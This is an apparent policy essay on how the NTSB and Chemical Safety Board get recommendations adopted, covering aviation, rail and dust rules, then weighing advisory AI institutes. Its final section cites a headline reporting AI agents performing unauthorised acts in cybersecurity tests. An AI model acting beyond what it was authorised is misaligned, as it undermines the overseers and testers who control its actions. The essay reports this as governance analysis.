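In January 2026 the NTSB completed its investigation and adopted 50 more recommendations. It addressed 33 to the FAA, eight to the Army and the rest to other bodies (NTSB, 2026). On a plain reading, about seven of the FAA's 33 would require new rules for airlines or aircraft owners. One concerns airline schedules at the airport and the other six cockpit equipment, including ADS-B In. Most of the rest are about how the FAA trains controllers, draws routes and runs its towers, which it can largely change itself.

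Yet the FAA was slow with those as well. WVTF's *Aviation expert warns delays in improvements pose risks to airplane safety* (2026) reports that all but one of the investigation's recommendations were still open at the end of August. The exception was presumably the urgent request to close the route. The need for rulemaking cannot explain the delay in most of the recommendations, though an open recommendation may be well under way, and seven months is short by the NTSB's standards.

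In September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, including its reply on ADS-B In. The FAA reported that it had reviewed helicopter routes in four of six major cities and ordered controllers to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. The NTSB did not dispute this, but said the FAA had not indicated whether it would pursue an ADS-B In rule. The FAA had met its duty to reply without accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

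### The ROTOR Act fails by one vote

Congress had begun working on the problem before the NTSB finished its report. In July 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act, with Senator Maria Cantwell as a co-sponsor. The bill would order the FAA to issue a final rule requiring every aircraft that already has to carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well by 31 December 2031. It would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft stop broadcasting.

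In December 2025 the House passed an annual defence bill with a section that let military officers waive the broadcasting requirement near Washington. Homendy called it "an unacceptable risk to the flying public", as Plane & Pilot's *ROTOR Act Set for Passage in Senate* reported. Cruz could not attach ROTOR to the defence bill, so he negotiated a separate vote on a version that would remove the waiver. The Senate passed that version without opposition.

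The House voted on ROTOR in late February 2026 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Pentagon had supported the bill but withdrew its support the day before the vote. It said the bill would create "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks", according to FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*. Cruz and Cantwell replied that the bill made exceptions for certain classified flights.

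The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under the procedure House leaders had chosen. Under ordinary procedure, 264 votes would have been more than enough. The leaders' choice allowed a late objection from one department to stop a bill that the whole Senate had supported.

### The NTSB and the ALERT Act

Leaders of two House committees had meanwhile introduced their own bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act. It covered more of the NTSB's recommendations than ROTOR but was weaker on ADS-B In. In its original form, it would have required the FAA to start a rulemaking on "collision mitigation technology" for certain aircraft and to negotiate the details with the industry, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*.

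A few days before the ROTOR vote, a newspaper quoted an anonymous NTSB official supporting the ALERT Act. Homendy responded on social media that anyone who said the board supported it, or that it fully addressed the recommendations, was "flat-out wrong". On 26 February all four board members wrote to the committees that they could not support the bill as it stood. The NTSB published the letter with a table comparing the bill with its recommendations.

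The committees then met with the NTSB over several weeks and rewrote the bill. The board said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the text posted on 24 March would require actions that, once completed, would address its recommendations. The House transportation committee approved that version 62 to 0, and the full House passed it 396 to 10 in April.

This is the clearest sign of the board's influence in the episode. The board had no vote and could not delay the bill, but its public refusal to endorse the text made it hard for the sponsors to claim they were carrying out its advice, and they changed the text within a month. The families' campaign and the narrow vote on ROTOR probably added to the pressure.

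Even after that approval, the Air Line Pilots Association, the main airline pilots' union, still withheld support because the revised bill did not require a full ADS-B In system on commercial aircraft. Cruz and Cantwell also opposed the bill. The House and Senate had now passed different bills, and neither could become law until both chambers agreed on one text.

### The case against a strict mandate

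Opponents of ROTOR objected to the cost and to how the bill specified the equipment, but they did not generally argue that pilots should know less about nearby traffic.

AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act* reported that Sam Graves, chair of the House transportation committee, wanted to exempt general aviation, which includes most private flying, from parts of the requirement. A panel-mounted system is a small expense for an airliner but may be a large one for the owner of an old four-seater. Private pilots can buy much cheaper portable receivers that show traffic on a tablet. The revised ALERT Act let some operators comply this way, as AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reported, and the private pilots' association AOPA supported the bill.

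The two bills may have been closer on this point than the argument over them made it seem. ROTOR also allowed cheaper alternatives, including portable receivers, for most private aircraft under 12,500 pounds, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The airline pilots' union had a stronger objection to portable devices in airliners. It wanted alerts built into the cockpit because a busy crew close to the ground may not be looking at a tablet.

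There is also a reasonable technical argument for leaving the choice of equipment to the FAA. Congress cannot easily update a statute when better equipment appears, and a newer generation of collision-avoidance systems is already replacing TCAS. The NTSB recommended that airliners carry the newer system as well as ADS-B In. But the FAA had for years used its discretion to avoid requiring ADS-B In, which weakened the case for giving it more discretion.

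Private pilots also complained that some airports used their ADS-B broadcasts to charge them landing fees. The practice gives pilots a reason to dislike a safety device, so the ALERT Act restricted it. Homendy had endorsed a similar restriction at a Senate hearing in February, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026).

Senator Jerry Moran said the cost would be inconsequential if there were another crash. That argument is persuasive only if another crash is reasonably likely and the equipment would probably prevent it, and a cost-benefit analysis would have to estimate both. But the FAA had not said whether it would begin a rulemaking, so Congress had to weigh the costs through negotiation.

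### An agreement without a law

On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle on the rules for civil aircraft. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported the next day that the agreement would require ADS-B In on aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* (AviationPros) reported that there was no bill text yet.

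The families of the people killed on the flight organised the event outside the Capitol where Cruz and Cantwell announced the deal. Jason Ambrosi, the president of the pilots' union, said Congress had to require the equipment because the FAA hadn't (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

The agreement did not cover military aircraft, which had been the sticking point since the defence bill. By the start of December, negotiators had not settled those provisions, and neither chamber had voted on a combined bill. Cruz hoped to pass one before the end of the year. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse. Both require compliance by the end of 2031, so even a law passed this month might not put ADS-B In on every affected aircraft until almost seven years after the collision.

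The restrictions on helicopters near the airport are less secure than a law would be, because the FAA can issue such an order in three days and relax it without asking Congress. The Army planned to resume training flights there in December, before Congress had acted. It postponed them after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and was then considering January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The flights need the FAA's approval, and the agency had not yet received a formal request.

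### Positive train control

Positive train control took far longer. The system tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the crew is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. In August 1969, two Penn Central trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB first requested automatic train control the following year.

The Federal Railroad Administration did not require positive train control, largely because the system failed the cost-benefit test. The agency concluded more than once that installing it would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. Individual railways had even less reason to act, since one railway's equipment had to work on locomotives that belonged to others.

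On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Thirty-four days after the crash, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. The law gave the railways until the end of 2015 to comply.

Congress could move so quickly because both chambers had already passed versions of a rail safety bill. The cost-benefit result had barely changed. When the regulator wrote the rule, it estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth, but Congress had required it to issue the rule.

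The railways were not ready for the 2015 deadline. They needed radio frequencies, new equipment on thousands of locomotives and software that worked across companies. They warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and some chemicals after the deadline, and Congress extended it to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. The railways finished installation in December 2020.

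During the wait for positive train control, an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people, and another derailed near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three. The NTSB found that the system would have prevented both derailments. The FRA's cost estimate and the NTSB's list of preventable deaths could both be right, because a measure can save lives and still cost more than the dollar value a cost-benefit analysis assigns to them.

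### Colgan Air

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, when he should have lowered it. The NTSB also found that both pilots were probably tired, though it could not tell how much this had contributed to the crash.

Neither problem was new. Fatigue was on the NTSB's first Most Wanted List in 1990. The FAA proposed new limits on pilots' hours in 1995 but never finalized them. A month before the crash, it published a proposal on pilot training.

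The law that the families had lobbied for set deadlines for several rules when it passed in August 2010. The FAA missed most of them:

- **Fatigue:** The Act gave the FAA one year. It issued the rule in December 2011, nearly five months late, and the new limits took effect in January 2014.
- **Training:** The rule was due in October 2011. The FAA issued it in November 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in recovering from a full stall, ten years after the crash.
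- **Experience:** The Act required airline co-pilots to hold the same class of licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. The requirement would take effect automatically in August 2013 if there was no rule. The FAA finished its rule about three weeks before then.
- **Pilots' records:** The Act ordered a database that airlines could check before hiring a pilot. The FAA issued the rule for it in June 2021.

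The cost-benefit test still mattered after Congress had acted. The FAA estimated that the fatigue rule would cost $297 million and produce benefits of between $247 million and $470 million, so it might not pay for itself even for passenger airlines. The FAA exempted cargo airlines because it concluded that the costs for them were much higher than the benefits. The NTSB objected that fatigue affects cargo pilots as much as other pilots.

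The 1,500-hour requirement did not come from the NTSB, and both Colgan pilots already had more hours than that. An Act of Congress can therefore go further than the board's advice in one respect and fall short of it in another. Investigators list problems, but lawmakers and campaigners decide which ones a bill addresses.

### Why Congress acted when it did

| | Early NTSB request | Accident that moved Congress | Deaths | From accident to law | Full effect |
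|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | 1970 | Chatsworth, September 2008 | 25 | 34 days | December 2020 |
| Pilot fatigue and training | By 1990 (fatigue) | Colgan Air, February 2009 | 50 | Nearly 18 months | January 2014 (fatigue), March 2019 (training) |
| ADS-B In | 2008 | Potomac, January 2025 | 67 | No law after 22 months | End of 2031, if passed |

In all three cases, the NTSB had identified the problem years earlier, and the regulator had either declined to require a remedy or failed to finish a rule. Congress took it up only after a crash killed dozens of people at once. The FAA did not issue an ADS-B In rule after the Ketchikan collision killed six people, nor did it move the route near Washington after 348 close encounters there.

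But the number of deaths does not explain how quickly Congress acted. Congress has been slowest to respond to the deadliest of the three accidents, and it passed a law within five weeks of the least deadly.

The readiness of the remedy does not explain the timing either. It seems to affect how long a rule takes to carry out more than whether Congress passes one. Positive train control was the least ready of the three when Congress required it, which is why installation took 12 years. ADS-B In was already on sale, but the Senate still could not get a mandate through the House.

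Organised families mattered a great deal after Colgan Air and the Potomac collision because they kept lawmakers' attention on the subject long after most news coverage had ended. The Potomac families also had the pilots' union as an ally with technical expertise. Nobody could have built a comparable campaign in the 34 days after Chatsworth, but a bill was already close to passing, and that was the important advantage.

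Opposition probably explains more of the difference. The railways disliked the cost of train control but could not stop a popular bill a month after 25 people had died, though they later won more time to comply. The Pentagon could stop ROTOR because its objection concerned national security and came when the bill needed two-thirds of the House. The chairman of the committee that handled the bill was also an ally of private pilots.

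Three cases cannot settle the question, especially since Congress took up all three. A fair test would include fatal accidents after which the NTSB asked for a rule and Congress did nothing, but those attract much less attention. Agencies also sometimes issue rules without an Act of Congress. In 2024, for example, the FAA extended safety management systems to charter operators after several accidents, all smaller than Chatsworth.

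## When the regulator declines: the Chemical Safety Board's record

The Chemical Safety Board first asked OSHA for a rule on combustible dust in November 2006 and has asked four more times since. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009, dropped it in 2017 and has not started again. Congress has passed no law requiring a rule.

The board cannot appeal against a refusal. It can repeat the recommendation, criticise the regulator in public, or make the same recommendation to a state government or a committee that writes industry codes. These bodies have often agreed, though what they adopt usually covers fewer workplaces than a federal rule would.

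### Combustible dust

Sugar, flour, sawdust, plastic and many metals can explode when they hang in the air as fine dust. The first blast may be small, but it shakes loose the dust that has settled on beams and floors, which then feeds larger explosions.

In 2003, dust explosions in North Carolina, Kentucky and Indiana killed 14 workers. The CSB investigated all three and then studied how common such accidents were, according to its page on the study, *Combustible Dust Hazard Investigation* (2006). The CSB found 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005. They killed 119 workers and injured 718 across 44 states, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* for one of the resulting recommendations.

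The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire codes, had already published several dust standards meant to prevent these accidents, but a plant had to follow them only if its state or city had adopted them. EHS Today's *CSB Urges OSHA to Issue Dust Standard* reported that Carolyn Merritt, then the CSB's chair, called the result "a patchwork of adapted and adopted voluntary standards".

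The board asked OSHA to turn the substance of the NFPA codes into a federal standard covering areas such as housekeeping, building design, explosion protection and training. OSHA carried out one of the board's smaller requests by revising its rule on how manufacturers warn workers about hazardous materials. It resisted the main request and instead began a national programme of inspections at dusty plants in October 2007.

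Less than four months later, on 7 February 2008, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia. The company had recently enclosed a conveyor belt beneath its silos, and dust built up inside the enclosure until something ignited it. The blast set off further explosions through the plant. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023), 14 workers died and 36 suffered serious burns and other injuries.

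### OSHA starts a rule and withdraws it

OSHA announced in April 2009 that it would write a dust standard. In October it published an advance notice, a step agencies use to gather information from the public before proposing a rule.

At this stage OSHA and the CSB agreed that combustible dust needed a specific rule. OSHA's inspectors had been relying on the "general duty" clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards even where no specific standard applies, and were finding an unusually high number of violations at dusty plants. ISHN's *OSHA takes first step to propose a combustible dust standard* reported that OSHA took this as a sign that it needed a specific rule, which it said would protect workers better than the clause did.

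The CSB had asked OSHA that September to proceed quickly. Iron dust fires then killed five workers at the Hoeganaes plant in Gallatin, Tennessee. In December 2011 the board asked OSHA to include metal dusts in the rule and to publish a proposal within a year.

Federal law required OSHA to hear from a panel of small businesses before proposing the rule, because the rule would affect many of them. The CSB's *Rulemaking Watch* (2017), which tracks the panel through OSHA's published agendas, shows that OSHA gave nine different dates for it between 2010 and 2016, the first in April 2011 and the last in October 2016. OSHA never held the panel, and it withdrew the project on 30 March 2017. The Department of Labor's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2017) gives the reason as "resource constraints and other priorities".

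### OSHA's side of the argument

OSHA gave the same one-sentence explanation for 16 projects that it dropped from its agenda at the time, including rules on construction noise and on violence against healthcare workers, according to the National Law Review. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of the new administration's view of regulation than of OSHA's view of dust.

But the dust rule had been in trouble for years before that, and OSHA had some good reasons to find it difficult. OSHA's advance notice, *Combustible Dust* (2009), defined the hazard to include particles "of any size, shape, or chemical composition" that could burn in air. One rule would have had to suit sugar refineries, sawmills and metal powder plants. Jess McCluer of the National Grain and Feed Association, whose industry the rule would have covered, said OSHA seemed to lose interest once it understood the complexity.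 The National Law Review (2016), which carried his comments, noted that OSHA was also trying to finish other major rules, including one on silica.

OSHA also has to prove more than the CSB does. Since the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision, OSHA has had to show that workers face a significant risk before it sets a standard. It must also show that available technology can meet the standard and that employers can afford it, and its evidence has to hold up in court if the standard is challenged.

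OSHA took more than 14 years to issue its rule on beryllium, a toxic metal. It asked for information in November 2002, finished its small-business panel in January 2008 and issued the rule in January 2017. Less than six months later, it proposed changes to parts of the rule. By comparison, the dust project was not unusually old when OSHA dropped it, just under eight years after announcing it. But OSHA had made much less progress on dust. It still had not completed the small-business panel, a stage it reached in about five years for beryllium.

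Cost was another obstacle. OSHA estimated that a dust rule would cost more than $100 million a year, according to ISHN's *OSHA's combustible dust rule moves closer to reality in 2014*. The CSB's count of deaths allows a rough comparison, using the $13 million that the Department of Transportation assigns to preventing one death:

119 deaths ÷ 26 years × $13 million = about $60 million a year

Preventing every one of those deaths would not by itself have justified a rule costing $100 million a year. Preventing the injuries, about 28 a year, and the destruction of whole plants would add considerably to the benefits, and the CSB may have missed some accidents. But no rule prevents every accident. A reasonable official could have decided either way.

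Manuel Gomez, the CSB's director of recommendations, answered the complaint about complexity in July 2013 by saying that the NFPA's code could be the "shoulders" on which OSHA stood, which would shorten the work. This is persuasive for the technical content of a rule, which OSHA would not have to invent. But it would not reduce the legal burden much, because OSHA would still have to show that the code's requirements were feasible for every industry it covered.

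The board also argued that dust accidents were still killing people. Between its 2006 study and April 2018, it investigated five more, which killed 27 workers (CSB, 2018).

### What the "unacceptable" votes achieved

The board made its strongest protest on 25 July 2013, at the public meeting where OSHA's Thomas Galassi spoke. The CSB (2013) announced that its members had judged OSHA's responses to seven recommendations, four of them about dust, unacceptable. The board also made a dust standard the first item on its own new "Most Wanted" list.

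The CSB's *Staff Evaluation Summaries* (2013) describe how OSHA replied to the other three. After a fatal explosion at the Motiva refinery in Delaware in 2001, the board wanted OSHA to make clear that its process safety standard covered certain storage tanks. OSHA promised in 2003 to do so in new instructions to its inspectors, but ten years later it had not issued them.

After the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, the board asked OSHA to require a safety review before mergers, staff cuts and similar changes. OSHA replied that its standard already required reviews of changes affecting process safety, and sent its regional offices a memo to clarify this. The board wanted the requirement in the standard itself, which was sensible given the trouble that OSHA's withdrawn letter caused at Clairton.

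The last of the seven concerned using natural gas to clean pipes. OSHA had decided not to start a rulemaking and had explained why, which is all its duty to reply requires.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described the planned rebuke as "extraordinary — if largely ceremonial". The dust rule's timetable supports that description. At the time of the vote, OSHA expected to hold its small-business panel in November 2013. It later moved the panel to April 2014 and then, by the end of 2014, to February 2016.

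Several speakers at the meeting told the board that many of the obstacles were beyond OSHA's control, according to Safety+Health's *Recap*. Beth Rosenberg, then a board member, partly agreed. She called OSHA's inaction a symptom of a larger problem that included hostility to regulation and hurdles in rulemaking. Mark Miser, whose brother-in-law had died in a dust explosion, said campaigners "don't know who to challenge", because OSHA, Congress and the President could each have been responsible. A public rebuke works best when one person or agency could plainly have acted, and it was hard to identify one here.

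### The Didion explosion and a fifth request

On 31 May 2017, two months after OSHA withdrew its planned rule, corn dust exploded at Didion Milling's plant in Cambria, Wisconsin, killing five workers and injuring 14. Even without the withdrawal, OSHA could not have had a rule in force in time, because it had not yet proposed one. A rule finished on the schedule the CSB wanted might have saved lives.

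The CSB's report on Didion, published in December 2023, contained its fifth request for a dust standard. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) for that request lists 13 elements for the standard and records that the new request replaces all four earlier ones. The board closed the Imperial Sugar request as "reconsidered/superseded", while noting that OSHA had never issued the standard. Counting only the requests closed as unacceptable would therefore omit OSHA's 14-year refusal from a measure of how often recipients refuse.

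The board also made nine recommendations to Didion. For 20 months the company gave no substantive answer to the board's letters, calls and emails, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Says Didion Milling Has Not Implemented Safety Fixes After Fatal 2017*. Didion's lawyers argued that a settlement with OSHA, which included $1.8 million in penalties, had dealt with the same issues. The CSB replied that it was asking for more than OSHA's rules required, and publicly criticised the company for not acting.

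Didion began cooperating in August 2025, and a year later it had carried out all nine of the board's recommendations. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Closes Didion Milling Recommendations* (2026) credits "certain actions by the CSB" without naming them. The public criticism was probably one of those actions. After the Imperial Sugar explosion, every recipient except OSHA also did what the board had asked, according to Safety+Health's *CSB gives status report on recommendations; notes lack of combustible dust standard*.

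The Didion settlement also counts in OSHA's favour, because it shows that the agency can punish dangerous handling of dust without a dust standard. OSHA has kept up its inspections too. In January 2023 it revised the programme and required states that run their own workplace safety agencies to adopt it or an equivalent, according to OSHA's *Federal Program Change Summary Reports* (2023). But inspectors can visit only a small share of plants, and the penalties at Didion came after the deaths.

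In February 2026 the CSB released a video about Didion and renewed its call for a combustible dust standard. OSHA had not started a rulemaking, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board renews call for OSHA standard on combustible dust*. In August, AIHA (2026) reported that three of the board's recommendations to OSHA from the Didion investigation, including the one for a standard, were still open.

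### California's refinery rules

A state can sometimes act when OSHA declines to. Federal law lets states run their own workplace safety agencies, which must protect workers at least as well as OSHA does and may set stricter rules. California's is called Cal/OSHA.

On 6 August 2012 a pipe thinned by years of corrosion burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The escaping vapour engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped without serious injury. The vapour then caught fire, and about 15,000 people in the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the following weeks. The CSB found that California's rules did not require refineries to formally review how their equipment might corrode or crack.

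The board sent nine recommendations to California's governor and legislature. The state's new refinery safety rules took effect on 1 October 2017, a little over five years after the fire.

The board had asked California for a programme run jointly by several agencies, under which refineries would report planned shutdowns and explain any delay in repairs. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2018), the state left out some of the details, but the board accepted the new rules as meeting the intent of its recommendation and closed it in 2018.

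Another recommendation took more than 11 years to close. In November 2014 the board asked California to collect safety indicators from refineries. These include early warnings, such as a growing number of overdue inspections, and records of harm, such as leaks. The board closed the recommendation as acceptable on 16 March 2026. By then refineries had to file a public form every June, and Cal/OSHA's auditors had added questions about the indicators to their checklists.

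The grade may have been slightly too high. The board had also asked for annual reports that analysed the data and identified poor performers, but its explanation of the closure, attached to a memo by Messer, does not mention any such reports. Coyle (2026) reported in *Review* that the board closed a recommendation from the Chevron investigation on the same day, addressed to the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association.

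Cities can also be useful recipients of CSB recommendations. In January 2026 the CSB closed its recommendations to the St. Louis Board of Aldermen that followed a pressure vessel explosion at the Loy-Lange Box Company, and judged the city's action acceptable, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026).

State and local rules apply only in the state or locality that adopts them, so California's rules protect refinery workers there but not in Texas or Louisiana.

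### How an industry code becomes binding

Industry codes can apply nationwide, at least on paper. In 2010, workers finishing the Kleen Energy gas-fired power station in Middletown, Connecticut, cleared debris from new pipes by blowing natural gas through them at high pressure. They vented the gas outdoors among the buildings and equipment, where it ignited, killing six workers and injuring at least 50.

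The CSB concluded that safer cleaning methods were already available. In June 2010 it urgently asked OSHA to ban the release of flammable gas for cleaning. The CSB praised OSHA for taking enforcement action against companies in the industry, but OSHA declined to write a rule. Galassi said at the 2013 meeting that the hazard was not widespread. OSHA preferred to see how well two recently revised NFPA standards worked before deciding whether to add its own rule.

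After the explosion, the NFPA wrote a new standard for cleaning and purging gas pipes, NFPA 56, which prohibits cleaning them with flammable gas. This was the ban the board wanted, but compliance was voluntary, and the NFPA cannot inspect building sites or fine contractors.

A code like this becomes binding when someone with legal power adopts it. The usual method is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation names the code, usually a particular edition, and requires people to comply with it. The code's requirements are then enforceable as if they were part of the law. A permit can do the same for one site. If a state's permit for a new power station requires the builder to follow NFPA 56, a builder who cleans the pipes with gas violates the permit. Even a code that no law cites may help an inspector, because it is evidence that the industry recognises the hazard, which OSHA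 has to show under the general duty clause.

The law usually cites one edition of a code, so improving the code does not automatically improve the law. In October 2026, for example, the EPA had to issue a new rule to update the voluntary standards cited in its limits on formaldehyde from composite wood, because the organisations that wrote the standards had revised or replaced them (National Law Review, *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026*, 2026). A regulator short of staff may leave an old edition in place for years.

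The dust codes have followed the same course as the gas pipe code. According to AIHA (2026), the NFPA's new dust standard, NFPA 660, requires hazard assessments for all processes and drops exemptions for some equipment, in line with the CSB's recommendations. The standard now has much of the technical content the board wanted, but whether a given mill must comply still depends largely on where it is, as Merritt complained in 2006.

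### The Risk Management Program rule

Even a rule that a regulator adopts may not last. The EPA's Risk Management Program requires plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances to prevent releases and prepare for emergencies. The EPA has revised it three times since 2017 and is now working on a fourth. The table draws on the federal rulemaking record, OMB's *View Rule*.

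| Date | What the EPA did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Added requirements on prevention, coordination with local responders and information for the public | An executive order on chemical safety under President Obama |
| December 2019 | Repealed several major parts and changed others | Three petitions for reconsideration |
| March 2024 | Expanded the rule again | An executive order under President Biden to review existing rules |
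| February 2026 | Proposed to undo much of the 2024 expansion | Executive orders under President Trump |

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the latest proposal a "near-complete reversal". The EPA argues that the 2024 rule duplicates other requirements and should match OSHA's process safety standard more closely. It also wants to remove burdens that lack specific data showing they reduce accidents. It expects companies to save about $235 million to $242 million a year, and points to a fall in the accidents that plants report under the programme.

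Aligning the EPA's rule more closely with OSHA's would produce substantial savings and reduce the extra work of following two agencies' different rules for the same tank. It would also spread the gaps in OSHA's standard to the EPA's rule, unless OSHA improved its standard first. The CSB has been telling OSHA about such gaps for more than 20 years, including the ones behind the 2013 votes. Board member Sylvia Johnson has said that both OSHA and the EPA "must strengthen their regulations on reactive chemicals", according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board reissues call for stronger process safety management standards*.

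The EPA's proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), also conflicts with the board's conclusions about the Chevron fire. The board found that plants would be better protected if they systematically considered safer designs and documented the results. The proposal would change the parts of the 2024 rule that deal with analysing safer technology.

The accident figures are in dispute. Releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years, according to SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026). This claim and the EPA's could both be true, because the EPA counts only accidents that are reportable under its programme, while a count of all harmful releases would include other plants and substances. Neither figure is much evidence of the 2024 rule's effects, because companies were still preparing to comply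 with it when the EPA proposed to cut it back. For the same reason, the specific data the EPA demands can hardly exist for a new safety rule.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (2026) objected that the public had 45 days to comment on the revision and only one hearing, compared with 60 days and several hearings for the 2024 rule. In October 2026 the government's agenda still listed the revision as a proposal. The 2024 rule remains law until the EPA issues a final rule.

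The EPA can reverse itself like this because Congress let it decide most of the programme's content. The railway regulator could not have dropped train control this way, because a statute required it.

### Which requests succeeded

Neither the number of deaths nor the quality of the evidence explains which requests succeeded. The Chevron fire killed nobody and led to new rules in about five years. Dust explosions had killed more than a hundred workers before the board made its first request, but there is still no federal dust standard, even though OSHA itself said in 2009 that one was needed.

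Local politics may explain part of the difference. The Chevron fire led thousands of residents to seek medical care, in a state whose unions were already pressing for stricter rules. Dust explosions mostly harm workers inside plants, which are spread across the country and across many industries.

OSHA refused both the board's broad request about dust and its narrow one about cleaning gas pipes, the second partly because the practice was not widespread. Both requests required OSHA to write a new rule. By contrast, Didion's managers could install equipment on their own authority, and the NFPA's committees could change a code without proving in court that every business could afford it. OSHA did agree when the board asked for better warnings about dust, which it could add to an existing rule.

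The board's less famous requests for rules have done better than these well-known cases suggest. Recipients had implemented more than half of the requests for regulation in the CSB's follow-up report, though that report left out every request that was still open, such as the one for a dust standard.

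## Does the precedent carry over to advisory AI institutes?

The record of the NTSB and the CSB offers only limited support for advisory AI institutes as they stood at the start of December 2026. The two boards cannot make anyone take their advice, but they can demand evidence, they keep public lists of their recommendations, and only Congress can repeal the statutes that created them. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have none of these advantages.

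The UK institute has still had some influence. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly answered one of its reports, though no law required it, and in November the Prime Minister read one of its conclusions to a parliamentary committee. It is harder to say how much of its advice developers have adopted, because the institute gives most of it in private.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading AI companies agreed to let it test new models before release. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within government, and no Act of Parliament defines its job or powers. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government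 changes* announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister.

The institute gets the models it tests under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents engage in unauthorised acts in cybersecurity tests*. It had tested more than 30 by April 2026, according to a written answer from the minister responsible for AI (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Developers often supply versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. These versions let the institute measure what a model can do as well as what its maker allows.

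In 2024 Computer Weekly relayed reports that the institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. WiredGov reported that a committee of MPs asked the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld a model. Naming was about the only sanction available, because the promise the developers had broken was not legally binding.

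The government then moved towards legislation but then stopped. In January 2025 it agreed that AI needed its own law and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). That October a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, but made no commitment. In November 2026 another committee of MPs found that the institute still depended on voluntary cooperation and called for an AI bill in the next session of Parliament.

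The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, summarised two years of tests. The institute also publishes findings on individual models, but no one is required to respond to the report or the findings.

### CAISI and the June executive order

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It also lacks a statute. In June 2026, a bipartisan group of House members proposed a draft bill that would give it one, along with $300 million over three fiscal years and the job of certifying the auditors who would check developers' safety claims, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

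Until Congress passes something of this kind, CAISI has to rely on voluntary agreements. It can test a model without the developer's permission only if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Several Chinese companies publish their weights, but the leading American ones generally keep their best models' weights secret.

That month, President Trump added a separate voluntary arrangement by executive order. He asked developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He told the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but not CAISI's parent department, to develop a classified process for deciding which models to cover and assessing them.

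A developer that ignores the order breaks no law. But unlike the NTSB's findings, the review's results are classified, so they cannot embarrass anyone. If the agencies find a serious flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, journalists and members of Congress may never learn that the developer had been warned.

### The argument from precedent

The case for institutes that can examine but not bind runs roughly as follows:

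1. Recommendation-only agencies get most of their advice adopted.
2. They do so because of identifiable features, such as access to evidence and public reports.
3. AI institutes have those features, or governments could give them.
4. So AI institutes can work without enforcement powers.

The claim that most advice gets adopted is roughly right for both boards over the long run, but it holds less well for recent aviation advice and for requests that a regulator write a rule.

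The features are a plausible explanation, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes. The best evidence on publicity comes from OSHA, which can also impose fines.

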